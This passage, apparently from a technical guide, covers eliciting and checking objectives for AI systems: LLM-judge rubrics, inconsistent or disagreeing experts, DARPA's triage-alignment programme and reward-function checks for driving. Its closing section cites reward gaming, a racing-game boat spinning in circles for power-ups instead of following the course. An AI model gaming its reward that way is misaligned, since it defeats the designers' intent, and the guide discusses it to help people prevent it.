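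The amount of data matters even more. On two tasks about answers to technical questions, the full model had no detectable advantage over the criteria when trained on an eighth of the data, or roughly 2,400 texts, but it had one when trained on more. An expert would need about 15 hours to give 2,400 answers at the pace estimated for the air taxi comparisons, which was 40 in about 15 minutes. For most elicitations, a good list of measures will therefore predict the expert about as well as a model trained without one.

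### Rubrics for language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents, which carry out tasks such as investigating a security breach, rely heavily on stated criteria because no program can check most of the work. They use a *rubric*, a list of written criteria with points attached, ideally supplied by practitioners. A second language model, called the judge, decides whether the agent's work meets each criterion. Developers use the total points as a grade when they test the agent and as a reward when they train it. Each criterion is in effect a measure weighted by its points.

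In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), the judge also links each item to the step of the agent's reasoning that it concerns. Two authors independently marked 664 items and agreed with the judge on 89.3 per cent. *Cohen's kappa*, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.76.

The closest agreement between judges and an outside expert is in *SecRespond* (2026), which grades agents on their response to a computer break-in. A security expert graded ten runs at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' scores. The expert's scores had a correlation of 0.96 with the judges' scores, and a version of kappa for graded scores was 0.94. Agreement is lower in other fields. In *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts agreed with the judge on 79 per cent of items, with a kappa of 0.59. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* (2026) reports 0.60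 for one expert, who could see the judge's scores while rating, which probably inflated the agreement.

Experts also disagree with each other, so a learned standard can't be expected to agree perfectly with all of them. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), two experts' ratings correlated at 0.81.

In *SecRespond* and *LexRubric*, the experts graded with the same rubric as the judge. High agreement therefore shows that the judge applies the rubric as an expert would, but not that the rubric contains everything the expert cares about. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics made language-model judges agree more with each other but not more with people. To find what a rubric omits, the analyst should ask experts for an overall verdict before showing them the rubric, then check how well the rubric's total score predicts that verdict.

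### The cost of an objective nobody can read

A model trained directly on judgements may predict experts better, but outsiders can't read it and object as they can with stated weights, because a neural network has millions of weights and none of them stands for waiting. The analyst can change one detail of a run and see how the score changes, but only for the runs they think to try. It is also harder to show a certifier what the system is optimising.

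The network is also least reliable on behaviours unlike the runs experts have judged, and an optimiser is likely to find such behaviours. A weighted sum can fail in this way too, but an engineer can read it and often predict the failure.

A learned model can help find missing measures without becoming the objective. The analyst can show the expert pairs of runs that the model and the weighted sum rank differently, and ask what separates them. Two annotators did something similar with the texts where Spangher and colleagues found the largest gaps. They could name properties such as clarity, novelty and a twist at the end, but no attempt to name what was missing raised the criteria's score by more than 0.025. A missing measure in driving may be easier to identify if it is as concrete as a glance over the shoulder.

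If a substantial gap remains, the analyst can add the learned score to the weighted sum with a small fixed weight. Suppose the learned score runs from 0 to 1 and has a weight of 0.05, while the driver's swing weights are 0.59 for the passing gap and 0.29 for waiting. With everything else equal, the learned score could make the car wait at most about ten seconds longer. It could not make the car pass at 120 centimetres instead of 150, because that would lower the weighted sum by 0.15, and the learned score can add at most 0.05.

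## Handling inconsistent answers and disagreement among experts

Experts contradict themselves as well as each other. The analyst should deal with each expert's own contradictions first, because unreliable answers can look like disagreement. If two drivers have identical standards but each independently answers 10 per cent of questions wrongly, one will be right and the other wrong on about 18 per cent of the questions (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

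### Why one expert's answers conflict

Suppose a driver says in the morning that she would wait 20 seconds for a wider gap, and in the afternoon that she would not. She may have misread a question, or her standard may have shifted during the day. She may be using a rule of thumb that produces circular preferences, which no utility function can fit. Or the two situations may have differed in a way that matters to her but that the analyst doesn't measure, in which case both answers were sound.

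The analyst needs to know whether inconsistent answers come from slips or from a missing performance measure. Asking more questions averages out slips, but if a measure is missing, more questions only make the analyst more confident in the wrong weights.

### Finding slips by repeating questions

If an expert answers wrongly with probability e, and one slip doesn't make another more likely, two answers to the same question differ with probability d = 2e(1 − e). The analyst can repeat some questions, count how often the answer changes, and work back to the error rate:

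e = (1 − √(1 − 2d)) / 2

If the answer changes on 4 of 20 repeated questions, d is 0.2 and the error rate e is about 0.11. This estimate is rough, because an error rate anywhere from about 3 to 32 per cent could plausibly produce the same count, but a response model needs an error rate and a rough measurement is better than a guess. The consistency ratio is a similar check for experts who state ratios instead of comparing behaviours.

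An expert who remembers her first answer will probably repeat it, even if it was a slip. The analyst should wait a few hours before repeating a question, move the scenario to a different road and swap the order of the options. A changed answer counts as a slip only if the expert sees a meaningful difference between the options. If she finds them nearly equal, the change indicates that the trade-off is close to the point where she values both options equally.

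### Telling drift from slips

Slips change answers in both directions, while drift changes them mostly in one direction. Suppose the driver changes her answer on six repeated questions, each time from waiting to passing. If slips were the only cause, all six changes would go the same way only about 3 per cent of the time.

When an expert's standard changes during a session, the analyst has to find out why. Her later answers are better if she has learned from the earlier comparisons how the car behaves, but worse if she has become tired or bored with watching cars wait. The analyst can fit separate weights to the answers from each half of the session, show her the behaviour that each set produces, and ask which she stands by. Asking the same few questions at the start, middle and end of every session makes such changes easier to spot.

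### Circular preferences

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people a series of gambles in which the prize rose slightly as the chance of winning fell slightly. Some people chose the bigger prize when the chances looked similar, but chose the better chance when comparing gambles from opposite ends of the series, so their preferences were circular.

A driver could do the same with these three passes:

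| Pass | Gap | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| A | 120 cm | 0 seconds |
| B | 130 cm | 10 seconds |
| C | 140 cm | 20 seconds |

If she ignores differences of 10 centimetres, she prefers A to B and B to C because the wait is shorter. But she notices the 20-centimetre difference between A and C, so she prefers C to A.

To look for circles, the analyst can have the expert compare every pair in a small set of n behaviours. If behaviour i wins aᵢ of its comparisons, then

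number of circular triples = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ aᵢ(aᵢ − 1)/2

Six passes make 15 pairs and 20 triples. If the passes win 4, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1 comparisons, 4 of the 20 triples are circular. With an error rate of 10 per cent, slips alone would make about 9 per cent of triples circular, or roughly 2 in 20. Guessing would make 5 in 20 circular. Four is high enough to investigate, so the analyst should repeat the comparisons in those triples. A circle caused by a slip will usually disappear.

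If the expert's preferences still form a circle, the analyst can show all three behaviours together, point out the conflict and ask which one the car should choose. It also helps to ask about differences too large for the expert to ignore. Every centimetre affects an optimiser's result, so its weights should come from comparisons in which the expert considered every difference.

### A missing measure

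When a measure is missing, the expert gives the same surprising answer each time the analyst repeats the question. The analyst should list the answers that the fitted weights predict wrongly, starting with the most confident predictions, and look for what those cases share.

Suppose the weights fail to predict 8 of the driver's 40 answers. A cyclist glances over their shoulder in 10 of the 40 cases, and 6 of those 10 are among the 8 failures. If the glances were irrelevant, an overlap that large would occur about once in 800 tries. But if the analyst checks twenty possible features, the probability of at least one such coincidence is closer to one in forty. The analyst can test whether the glance matters by constructing pairs of passes that are identical except for the glance. If it changes the driver's answers, the utility function needs a measure for it.

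A missing measure can also look like drift, for instance if the afternoon's videos happen to show wetter roads. The analyst should therefore show the questions in random order.

Some missing measures will be hard to name. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* reports that several physicians thought parts of triage (deciding which patients to treat first) were not "necessarily quantifiable". When an expert gives stable answers that nobody can explain, the analyst can use a model trained on judgements instead.

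### What a wrong answer costs

If an expert answers each question with a 10 per cent error rate, the chance of at least one error in seven answers is 1 − 0.9⁷, or 52 per cent. Five measures might take 45 questions, which raises the chance to 99 per cent. Methods that permanently discard weights must therefore allow for errors.

One wrong answer can lead the halving procedure to the wrong limit. The driver would wait up to 30 seconds to pass at 150 centimetres instead of 120, and seven correct answers put her limit between 29.8 and 30.7 seconds. Suppose she gets only the third answer wrong, saying she would not wait 22.4 seconds. The procedure discards every set of weights under which she would wait longer than that, including her true weights. It then offers waits of 18.3, 20.2, 21.3 and 21.9 seconds. She correctly accepts them all, and the analyst concludes that her limit is about 22 seconds.

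An error on the first question would have put the limit at about 15 seconds, and an error on the last would have put it at about 31 seconds. People make most of their errors on close questions, which tend to come late in this procedure, when an error changes the limit only a little. The 52 per cent figure therefore overstates the chance of a serious mistake, as long as the expert reads the early, easy questions carefully.

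The four yeses in a row are a warning sign that an earlier answer was wrong. Once the procedure has discarded the true weights, every later correct answer pushes the estimate towards the boundary that the wrong answer created. If yes and no were equally likely each time, the chance of four yeses in a row would be one in sixteen, so the analyst should repeat the question that set the boundary.

Asking every question twice, and a third time when the two answers differ, lowers the error rate per question from 10 to 2.8 per cent. The chance of at least one error in the seven results falls from 52 to 18 per cent. This takes about 15 questions on average.

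The analyst can also keep each set of weights until it has conflicted with two answers, so that a single error cannot eliminate the correct weights. To reach the same precision as before, the procedure must distinguish 128 small ranges of weights. Each range needs one pattern of answers for no error and one for an error at each question. With ten questions, that is 11 patterns per range, or 1,408 in total, but only 1,024 patterns are possible. With eleven questions, 1,536 patterns are needed and 2,048 are possible. Protection against one error therefore takes at least eleven questions instead of seven. Bayesian inference offers similar protection without a fixed limit on the number of errors, and is usually the better choice.

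### Constraints that never conflict

Shi and Knox describe their cutting-plane method as "conflict-free" and say it needs no procedure for resolving conflicts. This is true, because each question divides only the weights that earlier answers have not ruled out.

But the method would also produce a conflict-free region if the driver answered every question at random. It would narrow down her weights just as precisely, but the result would be meaningless. An analyst would discover that she was guessing by repeating a question, but Shi and Knox write that the method never involves asking "the same (preference) question twice".

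The method can't reveal circular preferences either. Once the driver has preferred A to B and B to C, every remaining set of weights scores A above C. Comparing A with C would not divide the region, so the method never includes that comparison. The guarantee simplifies the computation but is not evidence that the expert is consistent.

The remedy is to add some questions whose answers the method can already predict. After her wrong answer, the driver's remaining weights imply that she would refuse to wait 26 seconds. If the analyst asks her anyway, she will probably accept, and the contradiction shows that something went wrong earlier. The analyst should choose questions that have clear answers under the fitted weights, so that an unexpected answer is unlikely to be another slip.

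### How much experts disagree

Experts whose own answers are consistent can still disagree with each other. In *A Collaborative Crowdsourcing Method for Designing External Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, Cumbal, Göransson and colleagues (2026) asked 67 members of the public how a driverless vehicle should show pedestrians that it has noticed them. An expert in the human factors of automated driving rated the resulting ideas for effectiveness and feasibility, from 1 to 7. The researchers reviewed the expert's comments and found that the scores were internally consistent and that clarity counted for more than safety.

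Two other experts then rated the same ideas: an assistant professor with more than ten years in the field and an industry leader at a European car company. Their rankings correlated with the first expert's at only 0.11 and 0.23, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but in *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* the correlation between the two experts was 0.81.

The low correlations are imprecise. Their p-values (0.723 and 0.441) suggest that the experts rated about 13 ideas, so the true correlations could be as high as 0.6. The experts also rated each idea only once, so we don't know how similar each expert's ratings would have been a second time.

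However, using a different expert's ratings would have changed the design. The researchers combined the new ideas that the first expert rated highest. If they had used the second expert's ratings, they would have dropped a spotlight that follows pedestrians and added lit pavements and eye-like displays. With the third expert's ratings, they would have replaced a projection of the pedestrian's path with projected icons or text. All three experts liked a band of light around the vehicle.

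Some of this disagreement is about facts that researchers can test, such as whether pedestrians understand a signal. Cumbal and colleagues showed videos of the designs to 118 people. The design made from the public's most frequent suggestions got better ratings for user experience than the one based on the expert's favourites, but how quickly people felt safe to cross did not differ significantly. Before combining experts' objectives, an analyst should remove the questions that a test can answer.

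The remaining disagreement may reflect a real difference in values, which better measurement can't resolve. When explaining their decisions, some physicians in the triage study said they wanted to do the most good overall, while others wanted to find the patients who most urgently needed care.

### Averaging

Averaging works well when experts share a standard and differ only through slips. The average of four such experts has half the random error of one. Averaging works badly when experts want different things, because the result may match neither expert's preference and can depend on which quantity the analyst averages. Suppose one driver would wait at most 5 seconds for the wider gap and another would wait up to 45. The first driver's weights on gap and waiting are 0.25 and 0.75, and the second's are 0.75 and 0.25. Averaging the two limits gives 25 seconds, but averaging the weights gives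 a limit of 15. If the wait is 20 seconds, the car would wait under the first limit but not the second.

An analyst who fits weights with a logistic response model should rescale each expert's weights to the same total before averaging. The model fits larger weights for experts who answer more consistently, so without rescaling, the most consistent experts get the most influence, whether or not their judgement is better.

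Pooling experts' answers to fit one set of weights can create contradictions that no single expert's answers contain. Suppose a driver ranks three passing maneuvers A, B, C from best to worst, a cyclist ranks them B, C, A, and a passenger ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. An analyst who treats the majority as a single expert will find a circular preference and may waste time looking for a mistake in the answers.

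### Structured discussion

In the 1950s, researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, developed the *Delphi method* to collect forecasts from experts without letting the most senior or forceful person dominate. Experts answer separately and anonymously. A coordinator sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons for them, and the experts answer again. They repeat this until the answers stop changing much.

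For performance objectives, the experts' reasons are more useful than their agreement. A driver may realise that she left out a measure when she reads that a cyclist fears cars following closely. But if she changes her answer from 45 seconds to 25 only because the others said 20, the analyst learns less from her new answer than from her original one. The analyst should keep the first-round answers and ask everyone who changes an answer what persuaded them.

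The vehicle-interface study, which was not a Delphi exercise, shows how feedback can narrow a group's ideas. Participants saw earlier suggestions and the expert's comments, and more than half built on earlier participants' ideas. New kinds of signal became much rarer after the second of four rounds. Cumbal and colleagues think this probably happened both because participants liked familiar signals and because such processes tend to converge. An analyst whose panel settles on one answer will similarly be unsure how much of the agreement comes from the experts' own preferences and how much from the process.

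### Separate objectives

The analyst can instead keep a separate utility function for each expert or group and check where the functions lead to different behaviour. The two drivers above disagree strongly about weights, but both would wait for the wider gap if it took 3 seconds, and both would pass at once if it took a minute. Their choices differ only when the wait is between 5 and 45 seconds. If such waits are rare on the roads where the car will drive, the disagreement will rarely affect the car's behaviour.

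The person or body accountable for the car should decide the remaining cases, not the analyst who chose a formula. One possible rule is to choose the behaviour whose lowest score from any group is highest. This protects minorities, but it lets a group with extreme demands control the result and requires scores that are comparable between groups.

Separate objectives are the best choice when groups have conflicting interests. Averaging drivers' and cyclists' weights hides how much each group has given up, while separate scores let both groups see those concessions and object to them.

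### Fitting the system to one person

When experts disagree and no answer is clearly right, a system could also follow the standards of the person whose decisions it takes over. The US military's research agency, DARPA, has tested this idea in a programme called In the Moment, which it first applied to battlefield triage. In its announcement, DARPA (2022) gave the example of two experienced military leaders who face the same scenario and make different decisions. The programme defines trust as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm (Turek, 2024, *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program*).

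*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) describes each decision-maker by a few *attributes*, tendencies that affect their choices. The initial six came from earlier research and from cognitive task analysis interviews with triage experts, and included following protocol, avoiding risk and continuing to care for current patients. Cognitive scientists wrote 62 scenarios and labelled each option as showing a high or low level of an attribute, so the measurements depend on those labels being right.

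The main results come from slides by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*. They use four attributes:

- *Merit focus* is how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for the situation.
- *Affiliation focus* is how far someone favours patients with closer ties to their own military unit.
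- *Personal safety* is how far someone puts their own safety first when there is danger.
- *Search or stay* is how far someone prefers looking for more patients to treating the current ones.

Medics made a series of triage decisions designed to reveal these attributes, and each medic was scored on every attribute based on their choices. This resembles a set of comparison queries, except that the scores describe the medic's tendencies instead of the value of an outcome.

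### How the aligned system chooses

Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, describe the method that the software company Kitware developed for the programme. The system has a *target*, which is a list of the attribute levels it should show, each from 0 to 1. A language model reads the scenario and scores every option on every attribute, writing a reason before each score. It sees five similar examples with known scores, and the system can average several attempts. A simple formula then selects the option closest to the target:

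distance = √[(s₁ − t₁)² + … + (sₙ − tₙ)²]

where s₁ to sₙ are the option's scores and t₁ to tₙ are the target levels.

Suppose a medic's target is 0.8 for merit and 0.2 for affiliation. Treating an innocent bystander first scores 0.9 and 0.3. Treating a soldier from the medic's own unit, who caused the accident, scores 0.1 and 0.9. The distances from the target are 0.14 and 0.99, so the system treats the bystander first.

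The language model never makes the final choice, and people can inspect its scores and reasons. But the formula is not a utility function, because it penalizes options that exceed the target. A utility function that rewards merit always assigns a higher value to more merit, other things being equal. The formula also has no separate term for how badly each patient is hurt, so medical need affects the choice only through the definitions of the attributes and the options on offer.

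Matching attributes is also imperfect. *ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) tested an earlier method on the triage scenarios. This method only described the desired attribute in the instructions to a language model. Three of the four models chose the matching option about 75 per cent of the time, and the fourth did so 66 per cent of the time. A system that ignores its target would score 50 per cent, because each choice is right for one target, high or low, and wrong for the other.

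### Results with military medical staff

McVay and colleagues recruited 75 people from the Virginia Air National Guard and the US Army's 25th Infantry Division, 52 of them combat medics, and report results for 64. They measured each participant's attributes, then showed the participant decisions by a system set to a closely matching target, a system set to a poorly matching one, and a baseline system with no target. Participants rated how much they trusted each decision-maker.

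People trusted decision-makers more when the decisions resembled their own. The correlation between alignment and trust was 0.22 for systems aligned on one attribute and 0.23 for systems aligned on several. Both correlations are statistically significant, but alignment explains only about 5 per cent of the variation in trust. But when participants had to choose between the aligned and baseline systems, they chose the aligned one 85 per cent of the time.

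These results are compatible. Trust ratings vary for many reasons, including that some people are more trusting than others. In a forced choice, each person compares two systems, so even a small advantage can decide the result if most people notice it.

Kitware describes the programme's goal in two ways. In *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, the goal of the second phase, which began in April 2025, was to raise the preference for aligned over baseline systems from 60 to 85 per cent. In *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026), the goal is to raise the proportion of decisions that people delegate to AI from 60 to 85 per cent. The forced choices meet the first goal but do not measure the second, because participants could not keep the decision for themselves.

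Another experiment suggests that this option matters. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, built three AI advisers for each of 121 people. One shared the person's values and recommended the decision those values favoured, one matched only the decision, and one matched only the reasons. When participants could choose "none of them", they refused all three 12 per cent of the time when choosing an adviser to consult, but 38 per cent of the time when choosing one to act for them. Among those who let an adviser act, no type was reliably more popular. The participants were members of the public with everyday dilemmas, and medics overwhelmed with casualties may be more willing to delegate.

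The medics' attribute scores also predicted some of what they did in a less restricted virtual-reality exercise, such as whom they treated first and whom they evacuated. This is good evidence that the scores reflect more than how the medics answer written questions, though McVay and colleagues do not report effect sizes.

### The UK trial

In October 2025 the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ran similar trials in Colchester and at Brize Norton. ParaData, a website on Britain's airborne forces, reports that 16 Medical Regiment took part. Researchers measured participants' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. According to Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, these attributes included merit, affiliation and the weight a medic gives to a patient's likely quality and length of life. Participants reviewed decisions by a "medic" that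 was really an AI, either aligned or misaligned with them, and decided whether they would delegate to it.

Participants learned that the medic was an AI only after the exercise. This separates the effect of shared priorities from that of people's feelings about machines, but a real user would know from the start. In their work for the programme, Smith and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which people preferred humans to machines for life-and-death decisions, and another study that found the opposite.

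Dstl's account, published in March 2026, gives no figures, so it is not yet clear whether the American results hold for British medics. In the United States, the programme has moved on to cybersecurity, where decision-makers must balance keeping data secret, accurate and available.

### Whether trust means better care

People may trust a system because it agrees with them, whether or not they are right. In a pilot study reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025), 263 civilians with no medical or triage training also gave higher trust ratings to a decision-maker that made the same choices as they did. The correlations were 0.15 and 0.22 in two groups, similar to those among the military staff. Since untrained people show a similar effect, the medics' trust is weak evidence that the aligned system gives good care.

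The programme's reply is that it deals with decisions that have no right answer, so there is no separate standard of quality to judge them by. This is reasonable when two patients have equally urgent injuries, but some of the researchers' own scenarios are different. Ravichandran and colleagues describe one in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop the thief. The thief's injuries are more serious, and the baseline system treats the thief first. The system aligned to high "moral desert" (one of the programme's six original attributes, similar to merit focus) treats the other person first because they have more "moral merit".

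Some parts of triage have right answers. In *Virtual Reality Simulation for Assessment of Hemorrhage Control and SALT Triage Accuracy*, Kman, Way and colleagues measured how well first responders controlled bleeding and sorted patients after a simulated bombing. The same kind of test could check an aligned system. A developer could also apply the medical standard first and use a medic's attributes only to break ties.

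### Attributes a system should not copy

A medic may consistently favour their own unit, and an accurate elicitation will record this, but a machine should not necessarily do the same. Under the First Geneva Convention, only urgent medical reasons justify treating one wounded person before another. A system that copied a strong preference for the medic's unit could break this rule whenever the patient from that unit had the lesser injury. The patients, who have the most at stake, also have no say in the medic's preferences.

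One reply is that people can measure a tendency without endorsing it, and that it exists whether or not they measure it. Medics already make these choices, and a language model without a target still tends towards some options over others. Before alignment, one model that Hu and colleagues tested chose the options showing a high level of an attribute 61 per cent of the time. An explicit target at least lets people see and change which options the system favours.

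Developers can also leave some attributes out of the personal settings. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) acknowledges that someone must decide which attributes users may adjust, and that this choice can be subjective or arbitrary. A military medical service could fix affiliation focus at zero for every system and let medics set only their preference for searching or staying. Medics who favour their own unit might then trust the system less, because it would be less like them. The service should accept that loss, because their trust would depend on the system sharing a bias it is supposed to exclude.

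## Checking an elicited objective before and after training

An objective can reproduce every answer an expert gave and still lead to behaviour she would reject. The analyst can find some of the faults that cause this by examining the objective itself, and should do so before any training. Others appear only after an optimiser has searched for high scores, so the experts then have to review the behaviour it found.

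### Eight checks on paper

Knox and colleagues devised eight checks for reward and utility functions and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They examined ten of the 19 closely, usually with help from the papers' authors. Failing any of the first five checks shows a fault, while failing one of the last three is a warning.

| Check | What the analyst looks for | Finding or example in driving |
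|---|---|---|
| 1. Shaping | Rewards for technique instead of outcomes | At least 13 of 19 publications |
| 2. Order | Two runs that the objective ranks the wrong way round | 7 of 9 rewards scored a crash above staying parked |
| 3. Risk | The chance of disaster that the objective accepts | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour that earns a high score | A racing car that kept to the centre of the track |
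| 5. Missing measures | An outcome that nothing measures | Progress counts but passenger comfort does not |
| 6. Double counting | Two measures of the same outcome | Collisions and repair costs |
| 7. Trial and error | Numbers that designers adjusted until the system behaved | All 8 papers whose authors described their method |
| 8. Gaps in the description | Unstated rewards, ending conditions, discounting or step length | 9 of 10 papers |

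The second and fifth checks expose a fault in the objective from the swing-weighting interview, which gave weights of 0.59 to the gap, 0.29 to waiting and 0.12 to jerk. Suppose the car hits the cyclist without having waited and without any jerk. If the driver's value curve stays at 0 below 80 centimetres, the gap contributes nothing, but the other two measures are at their best, so the run scores 0.41. A car that waits 60 seconds and then passes smoothly at 110 centimetres scores 0.36. The driver would object to that ranking, but she never had the chance because every pass in the interview missed the cyclist. The objective needs a separate measure for contact.

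### Giving hints without changing the goal

The 13 publications that rewarded technique gave points for behaviour such as overtaking other vehicles or steering straight at all times. Technique is a means to an end, and *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs a simple case in which mixing even a little reward for means into a reward for ends makes the optimised system perform badly on the ends. The effect may be milder in other tasks, but a designer won't know that in advance.

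Learning from rare outcomes is slow, so designers often do need to give hints. *Potential-based shaping*, which Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999, does so without changing which behaviour is best:

new reward = R + γΦ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)

The potential Φ is a number the designer assigns to each situation. The discount factor γ, when below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 1 and Φ is the number of steps the car has progressed along its route. The car gains a point for each step forward and loses one for each step back, so it gains nothing by going in circles. When the run ends, for whatever reason, Φ must return to zero, and the car loses the points it gained. The hints then add up to the same total for every run from the same starting point, so the ranking doesn't change.

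The last part is easy to forget. In an example from Knox's lecture, a car earns a point for each of four steps and loses a point for crashing, so it scores 3, while a parked car scores 0. If crashing also cancelled the four points, the car would score −1, below the parked car.

None of the eight closely examined papers that used shaping described the hints separately from the true reward. Knox advises designers to write the true reward first, add the hints as a separate function, and plot the total reward with and without the hints during training. If the total with hints rises while the total without them falls, the hints are training the system toward the wrong behavior.

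### The indifference test

Even an objective that ranks single runs correctly can tolerate too much risk. To find out how much it tolerates, the analyst picks a bad run A, a safe default B and a good run C, then solves for the chance of success p at which the gamble scores the same as the default:

G(B) = p × G(C) + (1 − p) × G(A)

This is the standard gamble in reverse, because the analyst already has the utilities and solves for the odds.

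The earlier scores were 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. If p is the probability of a successful drive, driving and staying parked have the same expected score when 10p − 50(1 − p) = 0, which gives p = 5/6. Driving therefore scores higher whenever the car crashes on fewer than one trip in six. This threshold is easier to compare with accident records as a distance. If trips are ten kilometres long and the car completes five before crashing halfway through the sixth, it crashes once every 55 kilometres.

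Knox and colleagues compared the crash rates that the published rewards would tolerate with rough estimates for American drivers. Even the strictest reward would score driving above not driving for a policy that crashes 2,000 times as often as a drunk 16- or 17-year-old. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where this standard doesn't apply, but the others were for ordinary driving.

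The analyst can also use the test to set the crash penalty. If the accountable body accepts a crash on a fraction q of trips and a success scores 10, the penalty should be 10(1 − q)/q. For one crash in 100,000 trips, that is about a million points. Designers resist such penalties because a policy that crashes often early in training will learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a policy that already drives fairly well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The designer must also check that the training software doesn't clip large rewards. If it limits every reward to between −1 and 1, a crash subtracts as much as a success adds, and the accepted crash rate becomes one in two.

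The weight an objective gives to deaths can be compared with official figures. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020, based on what people will pay for small reductions in risk. If a trip were worth $10 to its passenger and nothing else mattered, one death in 1.16 million trips would be acceptable at that value. A regulator can object to a rate like this more easily than to a bare weight.

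### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

The checks so far rely on the analyst to think of revealing cases. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* of Muslimani and colleagues instead measures how far an objective's ranking of many behaviours agrees with an expert's. It is a rank correlation, known in statistics as Kendall's tau-b:

coefficient = (P − Q) / √[(P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)]

P is the number of pairs that the expert and the objective rank the same way, and Q is the number they rank in opposite ways. X is the number of pairs that only the objective scores as equal, and Y is the number that only the expert considers equal. The result runs from −1 for a complete reversal to 1 for perfect agreement.

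For example, the objective could be used to rank a successful drive, a parked car, a crash, and a policy that crashes on one trip in ten. With the same scores as before, it ranks the risky policy above the parked car. An expert would presumably rank those two the other way and the other five pairs the same way. P is then 5 and Q is 1, so the coefficient is 4/6, or 0.67. If the objective scored the risky policy and the parked car equally, the coefficient would be 5/√30, or 0.91.

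Nobody needs to know the true objective to do the calculation, and it works even when the expert has compared only some of the pairs. Potential-based shaping doesn't affect the result as long as the behaviours in each pair start from the same range of situations. The behaviours should differ widely, so Muslimani and colleagues took theirs from systems they had partly trained on different rewards. In their small test problem, a grid of 16 squares, coefficients from 12 runs correlated highly with those from 1,200. A car on a public road can do far more things than an agent on that grid, so it would need more runs.

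### What a high coefficient can hide

Twelve runs make 66 pairs. If the objective reverses the expert's order for one pair, the coefficient is 64/66, or 0.97. The two runs in that pair might be passes that hardly differ, or they might be a crash and a very slow trip, in which case the system would crash rather than arrive late. The coefficient is 0.97 either way because it depends on the number of reversals, not their seriousness. The analyst should therefore show the expert every reversed pair and reject an objective with a reversal she considers serious, however high its coefficient.

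The choice of behaviours can also hide a fault in the objective. Without the risky policy, the example above has only three runs, and the objective ranks them all correctly, so the coefficient is 1. Yet a crash on one trip in six is still acceptable under that objective. Some of the behaviours should therefore be policies that occasionally fail, with the failure rate stated in terms the expert can picture.

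### Two studies with practitioners

In 2025, Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. All 11 participants had done research in reinforcement learning. In the task, an agent in a grid has to eat as often as possible but cannot eat while thirsty. Participants saw a ranking of 12 runs and picked which of two reward functions better matched it. Each participant did this under three conditions: with the reward functions alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a plot of the two rankings.

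With the reward functions alone, participants picked the one that trained a better agent 65 per cent of the time, though three of the 11 made no mistakes. The coefficient raised this to 93 per cent, and adding the plot raised it to 95. Average workload on a seven-point scale fell from 3.19 to 1.96 with the coefficient and 1.83 with both. Participants also took about half as long with the coefficient, but the difference was not statistically significant and excludes the time an expert would need to rank the runs.

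Writing a reward is harder than choosing between two finished ones. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, 11 practitioners set eight reward weights for a simulated lunar lander. Six saw the coefficient after each change and five did not, although both groups could see how their weights scored each run. One of the researchers acted as the expert and compared 148 pairs of video clips, of which participants saw 15. Landers trained on the final weights touched down on the pad in 63 per cent of attempts when participants had seen the coefficient and 20 per cent when they had not. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Participants who saw the coefficient reported a 30 per cent lower workload, but they still adjusted their weights 44 times on average, compared with 50 for the others.

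Both studies used a stand-in for the expert. In the first, the ranking came from the task's own performance measure, so it was always consistent. The results are fairly good evidence that the coefficient helps a practitioner follow a given ranking, but they don't show how well it works when the ranking comes from a human expert, such as a ship surveyor, who may get tired and rank inconsistently.

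A computer can also choose the weights that maximise a smoothed version of the coefficient. On the same 148 comparisons, this led to landings on the pad in 70 per cent of attempts, about as good as tuning by hand with the coefficient. However, a high coefficient is not independent evidence if a computer or a person used the same comparisons to choose the weights, so the analyst needs different comparisons for testing.

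### What optimisation finds

Experts answer questions about behaviour that someone has selected for them, but an optimiser can produce behaviour outside that selection. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* cites the case of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course. Someone comparing ordinary laps would not have thought to ask about this behaviour.

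The driver's objective can also fail in a less absurd way. Her questions covered waits of up to 60 seconds, and she valued increasing the passing distance from 80 to 200 centimetres twice as much as avoiding a 60-second wait. If the analyst assumes that the penalty for waiting keeps rising linearly beyond 60 seconds, the extra distance is worth exactly two minutes of waiting. On a winding road where the next chance to pass widely is three minutes away, the car would therefore pass the cyclist at 80 centimetres, although the driver might well have said that she would follow the cyclist for ten minutes.

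*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes treating a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. The system then infers which other objectives fit that evidence and behaves cautiously where those objectives conflict. This reduced harmful side effects in the paper's tests. An analyst can apply this by recording the range of situations the comparisons covered and having the car hand over control, or take the safest option, outside that range.

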